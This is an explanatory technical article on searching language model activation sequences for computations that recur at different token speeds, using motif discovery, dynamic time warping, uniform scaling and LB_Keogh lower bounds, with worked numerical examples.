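# Finding computations that repeat at different speeds in language model activations

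## What does it mean for a computation to repeat at a different speed?

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability studies these activations, and the operations that produce them, to explain how a model arrives at its output. A candidate tool for this field is motif discovery under time warping, which comes from the analysis of time series such as sensor readings and brain recordings. A motif is a segment of data that occurs again elsewhere in nearly the same form, and time warping compares two segments while letting the time axis stretch or shrink. In a language model, researchers would use the method to look for internal steps that recur at different speeds, e.g. over five tokens in one prompt and over nine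 in another. No published study seems to have run the whole search on a model's activations, so the case for it rests on inference from ordinary time series and on separate findings about how models compute.

### From text to a sequence of vectors

Most language models in use are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream: every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back in. The width *d* is a few hundred in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

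$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. The two parts of a layer do different work. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately and uses the same weights at every position.

A researcher can record the residual stream at one layer for every token and stack the vectors in token order. The result is an activation sequence, a matrix *X* with one row per token and *d* columns. *MOMENTI* (Ceccarello, Monaco and Silvestri, 2025) defines a multidimensional time series in the same form, so a model with *d* = 4,096 yields the same kind of data as 4,096 sensors sampled once per token. The definitions allow the token index to stand in for time. *Exact Discovery of Time Series Motifs*, by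 Mueen, Keogh and colleagues, counts shapes and colour distributions as time series because both have a well-defined order.

The choice of layer matters because a motif in the embedding layer would be little more than a repeated phrase. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measures how much activations change from one token to the next, and it leaves out the embedding layer, where a change reflects only that the next token is different.

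### Motifs, trivial matches and the matrix profile

A segment is a run of consecutive rows of *X*. Lin, Keogh and colleagues, in *Finding Motifs in Time Series*, introduced the time series motif in 2002 and took the word from computational biology. Their leading motif was the segment with the most matches within a chosen distance *R*. Mueen and colleagues defined the motif as the single most similar pair of segments instead, and that is the motif pair. Similarity needs a distance, and the usual choice is Euclidean. For two segments of *m* tokens that start at rows *i* and *j*, it compares first row with first row, second with second, and so on:

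$$d_m(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \lVert x_{i+k} - x_{j+k} \rVert^2}.$$

Without further restrictions, a search for the smallest such distance returns useless matches. The best match for almost any segment is the one that begins one or two positions to its left or right, because the two share most of their data. This is called a trivial match. Mueen and colleagues give the example of a string containing ABABAB, where a search for patterns of length four would pair ABAB with the ABAB that starts two letters later, and the two share half their letters. They prevent such matches by requiring a minimum gap between starting positions. Ceccarello and colleagues exclude any pair whose starts lie within half a segment length of each other, which still permits some overlap; a gap of the full length permits none. Warping should make the problem worse, because a distance that tolerates stretching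 can largely undo a small shift, leaving almost no distance between a segment and its overlapping copy.

The matrix profile puts these pieces together. For every segment it records the distance to the nearest neighbour that is not a trivial match, along with that neighbour's position. In the notation of *Panache* (2026), which describes a motif search over many segment lengths,

$$P_m[i] = \min_{j:\,|i-j| \ge \mathit{excl}} d_m(i,j),$$

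where *excl* is the minimum gap. The lowest entry marks the motif pair. High entries mark segments that resemble nothing else in the data.

When a model performs a computation more than twice, a researcher wants to find a motif set, which is a group of segments similar enough to count as one pattern. Definitions differ in how they determine which segments are similar enough. *Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* (2024) builds on a definition in which a motif set has exactly *k* non-overlapping occurrences, chosen so that the largest distance between any two is as small as possible. Considering every pair prevents chains, in which A resembles B and B resembles C but A and C have little in common.

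All of this assumes that both occurrences have the same length. Suppose each activation is a single number, and the values at one place in a text are 0, 2, 5, 1. Elsewhere the same progression takes twice as many tokens, giving 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 1, 1. A search with four-token segments compares the short occurrence with five windows of the long one. The squared distances are 14, 25, 20, 13 and 50, so the smallest distance is about 3.6. If the text also contains the nearly level stretch 2, 2, 3, 2, its distance from the short occurrence is exactly 3, so the search ranks it above the true repetition. Rescaling each window to mean zero and unit variance, the standard correction for differences in height, doesn't change this ranking because it doesn't correct for timing. The distances become about 0.8 for the level stretch and 1.4 for the closest window of the true repetition.

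Longer windows don't solve the problem, because an eight-token window on the short occurrence also includes the four tokens after it. Trying every length in turn, as *Panache* does, doesn't help either, because each length has its own profile and a four-token window is never compared with an eight-token one. Dynamic time warping (DTW) removes this restriction by letting one position pair with several. The 0 pairs with both zeros and the 2 with both twos, so the total mismatch falls to zero.

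### Speed, counted in tokens

The two occurrences differ in tempo. The tempo ratio is the number of tokens one occurrence spans divided by the number the other spans, so it is 2 in the toy case and 1.8 for nine tokens against five. Tempo does not depend on clock time. A standard transformer applies the same stack of layers at every token, so a nine-token occurrence involves nine passes through the stack and a five-token occurrence involves five. The time those passes take depends on the hardware and on how many tokens it processes at once, and a model processes many prompt tokens in parallel.

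Three things can change the count. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep a common surname whole and cut a rare one into four pieces. The text may use more words for the same lookup, such as "the city where the government of France has its seat" instead of "the capital of France". Or the model may have to take more steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses short family stories in which a model must work out how two people are related by chaining two relations in one story and five in another.

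The number of tokens in an occurrence equals tokens per word, times words per step, times steps, so the tempo ratio between two occurrences is the product of the ratios of these three quantities. Suppose a one-step computation covers five words in five tokens in one prompt, and six words in nine tokens in another. Tokenization contributes a factor of 1.5, wordiness a factor of 1.2, and the number of steps a factor of 1, for a tempo ratio of 1.8. The ratio alone is not enough to recover these factors, but the meaning of a match depends on them. A factor of 1.5 from tokenization reflects how the words are spelled, whereas a factor of 2.5 from the number of steps, as between the two family stories, means that the model had more to do. Whether the latter is still "the same computation, slower" depends on whether "computation" refers to a single step or the whole chain.

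Wordiness is hard to distinguish from extra steps, especially in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Furuya and Tanimura warn that a longer trace doesn't necessarily reflect more computation, since models often keep producing redundant tokens after they reach the right answer. To compare traces of different lengths, they used linear interpolation to map each one onto relative token positions, which stretches or shrinks the whole trace by a constant factor. This spreads any extra length evenly across the trace, but redundant tokens after an answer come at the end, so a constant factor would misalign every earlier step.

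### Where a computation sits

A computation in a transformer need not occupy consecutive positions, although a search over segments assumes that it does. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, can read from the current position and all earlier ones, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. Elhage and colleagues found this even in models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. These models learn patterns of the form "A … B C", in which a head at token B attends to an A further back and raises or lowers the probability that C comes next. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) analyses larger mechanisms of this type, in which attention heads at a later token retrieve information that the model stored at an earlier one.

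A motif search has trouble with a lookup that joins token 12 to token 340. A short segment contains only one end of the lookup, and a segment long enough to contain both ends also contains 327 rows that may have nothing to do with it. Warping cannot discard those rows, because DTW has to pair every position with something. The assumption that a computation occupies neighbouring tokens looks safer where a model writes its intermediate results into them, as in a worked sum, though this is a conjecture. A motif search that worked in such cases would fill a gap that Barez and colleagues describe: most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

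The method also assumes that the steps of a computation happen at successive tokens, but they may instead happen at successive layers of a single token. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four models 15 two-step tasks, such as finding the antonym of a word and then capitalising it, with no intermediate answer in the prompt. They applied the model's output stage to the residual stream at the final token, layer by layer, to see which word each layer favoured. For "fast", the intermediate answer "slow" peaked in the middle layers, and the final answer "Slow" overtook it a few layers later. An activation sequence comes from one layer, so it has only one row for this token and can show at most one of the two steps, however much the token axis is stretched.

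How often models work this way is unsettled. If they resolved chained questions strictly layer by layer, each intermediate fact would become readable at an earlier layer than the fact that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions that chain up to four facts and found the order reversed in many cases. On four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject of the question only from layer 5.6. They saw no reversal on two-fact questions, which may explain why earlier work, which mostly used such questions, missed it. They suggest that models recall facts both down the layers and along the tokens. Findings also conflict on whether later layers combine partial results. An earlier study found no sign that they do,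 but a more controlled test in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* partly contradicts it.

So only some computations will leave a pattern across token positions. Running the search at several layers would find more computations, but it would still miss one that happens at layer 12 in one prompt and at layer 18 in another, unless the search also compared layers.

### Similar activations and shared mechanisms

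Everything so far concerns whether two segments look alike, but interpretability researchers want to know whether the model used the same mechanism twice. A mechanism here means the model components involved in a computation and the information they pass to one another, as shown by interventions, i.e. by changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues use the word somewhat more broadly, for any organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. The definition here requires interventions, following *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which requires a mechanistic explanation to trace a step-by-step causal chain. That paper does not accept a statistical correlation instead, and a small distance between two segments is such a correlation.

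*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) proves that two-layer linear networks can have similar internal representations while computing different functions, or different representations while computing the same function. There is therefore no general law linking similarity of representation to similarity of function. Networks that must withstand noise in their parameters have much less freedom and have to use task-specific representations. Linear networks are very different from language models, though the paper also includes simulations of nonlinear networks. The result also concerns separate networks, whereas a motif search compares two stretches of activity in the same network.

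*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from language models. It examines sentences in which a model must complete a phrase with the correct one of two names. One attention head has the same overall role whichever name comes first, but the input signals it acts on in the two orders have negative cosine similarity, so they point in broadly opposite directions. In the same comparison, two different heads carry closely matching signals. A distance between activations could therefore miss a shared component in the first case and suggest one that doesn't exist in the second.

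We also can't assume that prompts for the same task share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes separate searches for circuits, the sub-networks responsible for a behaviour, on variants of the same task with 600 prompts each. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. But *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that when the same task is given once as an instruction and once as a set of examples, the two versions share on average 73% of one class of task-specific components. Prompts in those two styles can differ greatly in length, so this result is more encouraging for finding one mechanism that runs at two speeds.

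Part of the conflict may come from researchers counting components at different levels of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks recur reliably across examples of a task, but disabling one task's circuit harms an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits built from single neurons are specific to their task, but only a small fraction of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Almost any two matched segments would therefore seem to share a mechanism if compared by heads and blocks, and hardly any would if compared by neurons.

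## How do dynamic time warping and uniform scaling measure similarity?

A search has to find two segments before anyone can test whether they share a mechanism, and the pairs it finds depend on how it measures distance. Dynamic time warping (DTW) and uniform scaling both allow for differences in tempo. DTW can stretch different parts of a segment by different amounts, while uniform scaling stretches or shrinks the whole segment by one constant factor. Sequences of single numbers are enough to show how both work. Applying them to activation vectors mostly means changing how they compare two positions.

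### The warping table

Let *x* have *n* values and *y* have *m* values. DTW uses an *n*-by-*m* table whose cell (*i*, *j*) holds the local distance between $x_i$ and $y_j$, usually the squared difference $d(i,j) = (x_i - y_j)^2$. A warping path is a route through the table, and each cell (*i*, *j*) on the route pairs position *i* of *x* with position *j* of *y*.

*Exact indexing of dynamic time warping* (Keogh and Ratanamahatana, 2004) lists the rules a path must follow. The path starts in cell (1, 1) and ends in cell (*n*, *m*), so the first positions pair with each other and so do the last. It never moves backwards in either segment, which preserves order. Each step goes to an adjacent cell (down, right or diagonally), so the path cannot skip a position.

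The DTW distance is the smallest total cost of any such path. A table of four rows and five columns already has 129 paths, and one of nine by nine has 265,729, so checking each path is hopeless for longer segments. But the cheapest path to a cell has to arrive from one of three neighbours, and the part of it that leads to that neighbour must itself be the cheapest way there. Writing $\gamma(i,j)$ for the lowest total on arrival at a cell gives the recurrence

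$$\gamma(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{\gamma(i-1,j-1),\ \gamma(i-1,j),\ \gamma(i,j-1)\},$$

with $\gamma(0,0) = 0$ and infinite values everywhere else outside the table. The distance is $\gamma(n,m)$, and the work grows with the number of cells, *nm*. Some authors take a square root at the end. This doesn't change which candidate is closest, and the figures below leave it out.

The table below aligns *x* = (1, 3, 4, 1) with *y* = (1, 1, 3, 5, 1). Each cell gives the local cost and then the running total, and the path with the lowest total cost is in bold.

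| | $y_1 = 1$ | $y_2 = 1$ | $y_3 = 3$ | $y_4 = 5$ | $y_5 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | **0 / 0** | **0 / 0** | 4 / 4 | 16 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| $x_2 = 3$ | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | **0 / 0** | 4 / 4 | 4 / 8 |
| $x_3 = 4$ | 9 / 13 | 9 / 13 | 1 / 1 | **1 / 1** | 9 / 10 |
| $x_4 = 1$ | 0 / 13 | 0 / 13 | 4 / 5 | 16 / 17 | **0 / 1** |

For cell (3, 4), the squared difference is (4 − 5)² = 1 and the three neighbours have totals of 0, 4 and 1. Adding the smallest of these gives a new total of 1 + 0 = 1. Tracing the smallest totals back from the last cell gives the path (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5). The distance is 1, all of it from the peak, which is 4 in *x* and 5 in *y*. The extra token at the start of *y* adds nothing to the distance, so the distance doesn't reflect how long *y* stayed at its first value.

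If the segments have equal lengths, a path along the diagonal gives a total equal to the squared Euclidean distance. DTW can always choose that path, so its total is never larger. Keogh and Ratanamahatana compared the two measures on a standard artificial problem with three classes of curve: a plateau, a rising ramp and a falling ramp, each starting at a random moment and lasting a random time. They assigned each curve the class of its nearest neighbour. Euclidean distance misclassified 27% of the curves and DTW misclassified 2.7%, though DTW took about 230 times as long. The problem suited DTW because the differences in timing carried no information about the class.

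### Restricting the path

An unrestricted path may pair a single token with most of the other segment. Keogh and Ratanamahatana report that virtually all practitioners prevent this by limiting how far the path may stray from the diagonal. The simplest limit is the Sakoe-Chiba band, which allows a cell only if

$$|i - j| \le r.$$

The number *r* is the warping window, also called the Sakoe-Chiba band after two speech researchers. In *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, Sakoe and Chiba (1978) set *r* to 6 in their first experiments. They took one measurement every 18 milliseconds, so matched points in two recordings of a word could be at most 108 milliseconds apart.

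For a language model, the unit is a token position. The path in the table above fits inside a band with *r* = 1. No path fits inside a band with *r* = 0, because the final cell (4, 5) is off the diagonal. In general, *r* can't be smaller than the difference in length between the two sequences. Comparing five tokens with nine requires an *r* of at least 4, which already allows 35 of the 45 cells, so the band restricts very little. How far *r* should exceed this minimum depends on the data.

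The Itakura parallelogram restricts the path by its slope as seen from the two corners. Myers, Rabiner and Rosenberg (1980), in *Performance Tradeoffs in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Isolated Word Recognition*, write the usual version, with slopes between ½ and 2, as

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(i-1) \le j \le 1 + 2(i-1), \qquad m + 2(i-n) \le j \le m + \tfrac{1}{2}(i-n).$$

The first condition keeps the cells that a path can reach from the start, and the second keeps those from which it can still reach the end. The region is widest in the middle and narrows to a point at both corners. In the worked example, cell (1, 2) now lies outside the region, so the best remaining path has to pair $x_2 = 3$ with $y_2 = 1$, and the distance rises from 1 to 5. The distance between a language model's activations would presumably rise in the same way if the extra tokens came at the beginning of a segment,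 e.g. because the phrase opened with a rare surname that the tokenizer had split into pieces. Aligning five tokens with nine requires a slope of (9 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 2, the most this constraint allows, so the parallelogram shrinks to a single line and leaves no room for local adjustment.

Sakoe and Chiba proposed limiting the individual steps instead. After *a* consecutive steps along one axis, the path must take at least *b* diagonal steps before it may continue along that axis, and the ratio *P* = *b*/*a* measures how strict the limit is. *P* = 0 imposes no limit, and an infinite *P* forces the path onto the diagonal. They worried that an unlimited path could pair a brief piece of a consonant with an entire steady vowel, which would make different words look alike. They tested the limit on ten speakers' recordings of Japanese digits, with two ways of weighting the steps. *P* = 1 gave the fewest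 errors under one weighting, and limits up to *P* = 1 made no difference under the other. Keogh and Ratanamahatana point out that marking every cell a legal path can reach turns any limit on steps into a limit on cells, and that the marked region can look much like a parallelogram.

### Why DTW breaks the triangle inequality

Unlike Euclidean distance, DTW doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from *a* to *c* never be greater than the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*. Take *a* = (0, 0, 0), *b* = (0, 0, 1) and *c* = (0, 1, 1). The distance from *a* to *b* is 1, and the distance from *b* to *c* is 0, since both zeros in *b* can match the single zero in *c*, and both ones in *c* can match the single one in *b*. But the distance from *a* to *c* is 2. The inequality still fails if we take square roots or use absolute differences instead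 of squared differences.

The triangle inequality fails because DTW computes a separate path for each pair. Between *b* and *c*, repeating the 1 adds nothing to the distance. Between *a* and *c*, each copy of the 1 has to pair with a zero, which adds 1. The gap can grow without limit as the segments get longer. For nine-token segments where *a* is all zeros, *b* is eight zeros followed by a 1, and *c* is a zero followed by eight 1s, the distance is 1 between *a* and *b*, 0 between *b* and *c*, and 8 between *a* and *c*.

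A common way to speed up a search is to skip comparisons by reasoning that if *a* is close to *b*, and *b* is far from *c*, then *a* must be far from *c*. This reasoning is invalid under DTW, so searches have to rely on lower bounds instead. DTW also doesn't guarantee, as a true metric would, that two segments within *R* of a third are at most 2*R* apart. Anyone assembling a motif set therefore has to compare its members with one another directly.

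### Uniform scaling

Keogh, Palpanas and colleagues (2004), in *Indexing Large Human-Motion Databases*, wanted to find a movement such as a punch in motion-capture recordings, whether the actor had performed it quickly or slowly. They stretch a segment *x* of length *n* to length *p* by the formula

$$x^{(p)}_j = x_{\lceil j\,n/p \rceil}, \qquad 1 \le j \le p,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The ratio *p*/*n* is the scaling factor. They then compare the stretched segment with the first *p* values of the longer sequence, position by position, and ignore whatever comes after. Repeating this for every *p* from *n* to *m* and keeping the lowest cost gives the best scaled match.

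Stretching *x* = (1, 3, 4, 1) to five values gives the indices 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, which round up to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, so the stretched segment is (1, 3, 4, 1, 1). Its squared differences from *y* = (1, 1, 3, 5, 1) are 0, 4, 1, 16 and 0, which total 21. Comparing the original *x* with the first four values of *y* also gives a total of 21, while DTW on all of *x* and *y* gives 1.

Part of the difference comes from rounding. The formula happened to put the extra token at the end of *x*, but in *y* it comes at the start. Fu, Keogh and colleagues (2007) note in *Scaling and time warping in time series querying* that one may round down or interpolate instead. Rounding down, with the indices shifted to begin at 1, gives (1, 1, 3, 4, 1) and a cost of 1. Linear interpolation between fixed endpoints gives (1, 2.5, 3.5, 3.25, 1) and a cost of about 5.6. These choices should make little difference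 on a recording with hundreds of samples, but on a five-token segment they can determine whether there is a match at all. A study of language models that uses uniform scaling would therefore need to report its resampling rule.

A constant factor works when the tempo difference is steady. Stretching the earlier toy segment 0, 2, 5, 1 to twice its length reproduces its eight-token counterpart exactly. Unrestricted DTW also matches that pair with zero distance, but Keogh, Palpanas and colleagues show why uniform scaling is still needed. They compare two one-second recordings of the same person's heart. One has two beats, and the other, taken during exercise, has three. DTW must account for every position in both recordings, and there's no sensible way to map two beats onto three. Uniform scaling stretches the faster recording until the beats line up, and drops the part that runs past the end.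 They also clustered three pairs of artificial curves whose lengths varied slightly around 256 samples. Uniform scaling grouped each curve with its partner, while DTW did no better than Euclidean distance.

The heartbeat problem likely also arises in language models. If a model's activations repeat a similar pattern for each relation it chains together, the family stories with two relations would produce two copies of the pattern and those with five would produce five, so DTW could not align the full sequences. Matching the shorter sequence to only the opening part of the longer one could still pair the first two relations.

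Uniform scaling fails when the tempo changes within a segment. *Separating Timing, Movement Conditions and Individual Differences*, a study of human movement, describes the usual practice of rescaling each movement to run from 0% to 100% of its duration. After this rescaling, the moments of peak acceleration still varied considerably, so part of the variation in timing was nonlinear. Furuya and Tanimura's relative token positions rescale reasoning traces in the same way. DTW suits local variation, such as when a surname is split into four tokens but the words around it take no more tokens than before. A consistently wordier style is closer to stretching by a constant factor, and a single pair of prompts can easily differ in both ways.

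### Scaling first, warping second

Fu and colleagues combine the two distances in what they call scaled and warped matching. For a query *x* of length *n* and a candidate *y* of length *m*, they take the first *q* values of *y*, rescale them to length *n*, and apply DTW with a band of width *r*. They do this for every permitted *q* and keep the smallest result:

$$\mathrm{SWM}(x,y) = \min_{\lceil n/l \rceil \,\le\, q \,\le\, \min(ln,\,m)} \mathrm{DTW}_r\big(y_{1:q}\ \text{rescaled to length } n,\ x\big).$$

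Here *l* is the largest permitted scaling factor. They keep *l* at 2 or below, so a segment can at most double or halve in length. They say this covers the flexibility documented in virtually every field they know of.

Their example is two keyboard performances of "Happy Birthday to You" in the same key, one much faster than the other. DTW alone aligned them poorly. Stretching the faster performance by 1.54, the best factor for scaling alone, helped but still paired a high note on "birth" in one performance with a lower note on "happy" in the other. Scaling and warping together aligned the words correctly, at a factor of 1.40. This difference in the best factor is a reason to search over scaling and warping at once. Earlier music-retrieval systems ran DTW at a fixed set of tempos, nine in one case. Fu and colleagues object that this is slow and can miss a better match between two of the tempos.

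In the worked example, stretching *x* to (1, 3, 4, 1, 1) and then warping it against *y* with *r* = 1 brings the cost from 21 back to 1, because warping corrects the token that rounding misplaced.

Scaling first also makes the band useful again. Without scaling, aligning a five-token segment with a nine-token one requires *r* = 4, even if the difference in tempo is steady. Once both have nine positions, a steady difference requires no warping, so a band with *r* = 1 or 2 limits only local departures from the steady tempo difference. Myers and colleagues found something similar in speech research decades earlier. They stretched or compressed both words to a fixed length before applying a simplified DTW, and this performed as well as or better than every other version they tested.

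The combination therefore looks like the better default for token sequences, because tempo differences in text have both global and local sources. This is an inference from music and speech, where segments typically contain far more samples than a short phrase has tokens. The combination also doesn't solve the heartbeat problem when the extra repetitions fall in the middle of a segment, because it can drop only material after the matched part.

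### From numbers to activation vectors

An activation sequence has a vector at each position, so the local cost must compare two vectors. The squared Euclidean cost adds up the squared differences over all *d* coordinates:

$$d(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (x_{i,k} - y_{j,k})^2.$$

The most natural alternative is the cosine cost, $1 - \cos(x_i, y_j)$, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. Either cost fits into the recurrence unchanged and gives one table and one path shared by all coordinates. Sakoe and Chiba used a shared path in 1978, with ten frequency channels per moment of speech. The software library DTAIDistance does the same in its function for multidimensional sequences.

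Another option is to run DTW separately on each coordinate and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{DTW}_I(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathrm{DTW}(x_{\cdot,k},\, y_{\cdot,k}).$$

Dynamic time warping can align all coordinates along one shared path or give each coordinate its own. Shokoohi-Yekta, Hu and colleagues show in *Generalizing Dynamic Time Warping to the Multi-Dimensional Case Requires an Adaptive Approach* that neither is always more accurate. Separate paths do better when one coordinate lags behind another by a varying amount, as when a cricket umpire signals with both hands and one hand trails. They tested both options on 5,000 handwritten letters, recorded as horizontal and vertical pen movements. A shared path made fewer errors on the original data, where a single pen produces both movements. Separate paths made fewer when the vertical movement was artificially delayed, and the wrong choice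 could almost double the error rate.

There is a strong case for using a shared path when comparing activations. Suppose that a two-coordinate activation goes through the states (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) in one segment and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) in another, so that the same two events happen in opposite orders. The first coordinate is 0, 1, 0, 0 in one segment and 0, 0, 1, 0 in the other, and warping aligns these with a distance of 0. The second coordinate also has a distance of 0, so the separate distances add up to 0. With a shared path, the distance is 2. A search for repeated computations should distinguish these segments, because finding an antonym and then capitalising it is a different procedure from capitalising first.

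Separate paths also let one token's coordinates match different tokens in the other segment. The first coordinate of token 5 might match token 7 while the second matches token 9, even though the model never produced a vector combining those values from tokens 7 and 9. A shared path keeps each token's coordinates together as one state, which is how the next layer receives them. Shokoohi-Yekta and colleagues make a similar point with an address book. Finding "Anne Smith" and "Bob Price" is weak evidence that it contains an Anne Price, whereas finding "Anna Price" is much better evidence.

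Using separate paths also makes the distance depend on the choice of axes. A shared path gives the same result however the axes are rotated, because rotation doesn't change the Euclidean distance between any two vectors. In the example above, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the separate-path distance from 0 to 1, while the shared-path distance stays at 2. A distance that depends on the axes is hard to interpret unless individual coordinates have a meaning of their own, as the neurons inside an MLP may.

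When the distance is a sum of squared differences, separate warping can never give a larger total than shared warping, because every coordinate can use the shared path. With 4,096 coordinates, there are 4,096 chances to find a path with a smaller total. A lag between features could still occur in a language model, for example if it recorded a person's name and their location at the same token in one prompt and at successive tokens in another. Researchers who suspected this could divide the activation into a few meaningful groups of directions and warp each group separately, but they would first need evidence that the groups were real.

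### What normalization discards

A DTW distance is a sum, so longer segments tend to have larger distances. To adjust for this, we can find the path with the lowest total and divide that total by the number of pairs on the path (in the worked example, 1/5 = 0.2). The result may not be the lowest average available, because a path with a higher total may have a lower average if it contains more pairs. The recurrence can discard such a path because it keeps only the lowest total for each cell. Myers and colleagues conclude that a recurrence of this kind can't minimise an average when the number of pairs depends on the path.

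Sakoe and Chiba avoided the problem by weighting the steps. In their symmetric version, the starting cell and every diagonal step count twice and every other step counts once, so the weights add up to *n* + *m* whichever path DTW takes. With these weights, the example gives 2/9, or about 0.22. Their asymmetric version counts only progress along one segment and divides by that segment's length, which can leave some positions of the other segment out of the total. It made more errors than the symmetric version in their tests, although the gap narrowed as they tightened the slope limit. Dividing by length in either version discards how long the match is. A forty-token match with a distance of 0.2 per pair ranks no higher than a four-token match with the same distance per pair, though the longer match is much less likely to be an accident.

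Another set of choices concerns the values themselves. Shokoohi-Yekta and colleagues rescale each dimension to mean zero and unit variance before they apply DTW, because small differences in offset and scale can swamp similarities in shape, and because sensors may record in different units. Applied to one segment at a time, this removes the level and the size of every coordinate's movements. The coordinates of an activation don't have different units, so one of the two reasons for doing it is absent. The costs are considerable:

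- A coordinate that reads 2.00, 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 becomes identical to one that reads 0, 10, 0, 0, so noise in a nearly constant coordinate counts as much as a large change.
- A coordinate that stays high throughout a segment, perhaps because it marks the text as arithmetic, loses that information when its mean is subtracted.
- Rescaling can undo the warping. Without it, 0, 2, 5, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 1 have a DTW distance of 0. But the extra zeros lower the mean of the second segment and alter its variance, and after rescaling the distance is about 1.5.

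Normalizing each coordinate with a mean and variance computed once, over a large body of text, avoids most of this. It keeps a few highly variable coordinates from dominating the distance, and it applies the same correction to every segment, so repeated values still align without adding to the distance. But it stretches some axes more than others, which makes the distance depend on the choice of axes again. Subtracting only the overall mean would not introduce this dependence.

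A researcher can also rescale every activation vector to length 1. The squared Euclidean cost then equals exactly twice the cosine cost, so both costs give the same path and the same ranking of candidates. Rescaling discards the norm, which is the length of the activation vector. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a squared Euclidean cost of 25 before rescaling, but their cosine cost is 0. Sakoe and Chiba similarly divided each frequency channel by the sum of all channels at every moment. This kept the balance of frequencies but removed loudness, which has little to do with which digit a speaker is saying.

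It is less clear that the norm of an activation can be ignored. Many transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP block, which suggests that direction matters more to the next step. But the block adds its output to the vector from before rescaling, and an addition of a given size changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. Two tokens whose activations have the same direction but different norms can therefore have different directions one layer later. A search could use the cosine cost to find candidates and record the norms, so that researchers can check whether the matched segments also have similar norms.

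## How do lower bounds avoid most of the warping calculations?

Searching an activation sequence of 100,000 tokens involves about five billion pairs of segments for each segment length, and DTW has to fill in a quadratic table for each pair. An exact algorithm that is much faster in the worst case probably doesn't exist, because it would contradict the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime* (2026) proves that the same conditional limit holds even when only very small distances matter, as in a search for close matches. Practical searches therefore try to skip most of the tables.

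A lower bound is a quickly computed number that never exceeds the true DTW distance. The search keeps the smallest DTW distance found so far, *b*, and computes the lower bound for each new candidate first. If the bound is *b* or more, the true distance is too, so the search skips the candidate. Otherwise the search computes DTW in full and updates *b* if the result is smaller. Keogh and Ratanamahatana require a bound to be fast, taking time at most proportional to the segment length, and tight, meaning close to the true distance. A bound of zero, for example, is always valid but too loose to eliminate any candidates.

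This pruning is exact, meaning that the search finds the same smallest distance as if it had filled in every table. But a bound that sometimes exceeds the true distance can discard the best match without warning. Keogh and Ratanamahatana reimplemented an earlier indexing method whose developers had claimed that it never missed a match. In 39,200 trials, it returned the true best match 613 times, which was not significantly different from chance.

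### An envelope around the query

The bound that most later work builds on is LB_Keogh, which Keogh introduced in 2002. Take a query *q* and a candidate *t*, each with *n* values, and a warping window *r*. Position *j* of the candidate may pair only with query positions from *j* − *r* to *j* + *r*. The largest and smallest query values in that range form an upper and a lower envelope:

$$U_j = \max_{|i-j| \le r} q_i, \qquad L_j = \min_{|i-j| \le r} q_i.$$

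The bound adds up the squared distances by which the candidate leaves the envelope:

$$\mathrm{LB\_Keogh}(q,t) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \begin{cases} (t_j - U_j)^2 & \text{if } t_j > U_j \\ (L_j - t_j)^2 & \text{if } t_j < L_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For *q* = (1, 3, 4, 1), *t* = (1, 1, 3, 5) and *r* = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
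| Query *q* | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Upper envelope *U* | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lower envelope *L* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate *t* | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Squared excursion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bound is 1. The DTW distance is 17, from the path (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,4), and the squared Euclidean distance is 21.

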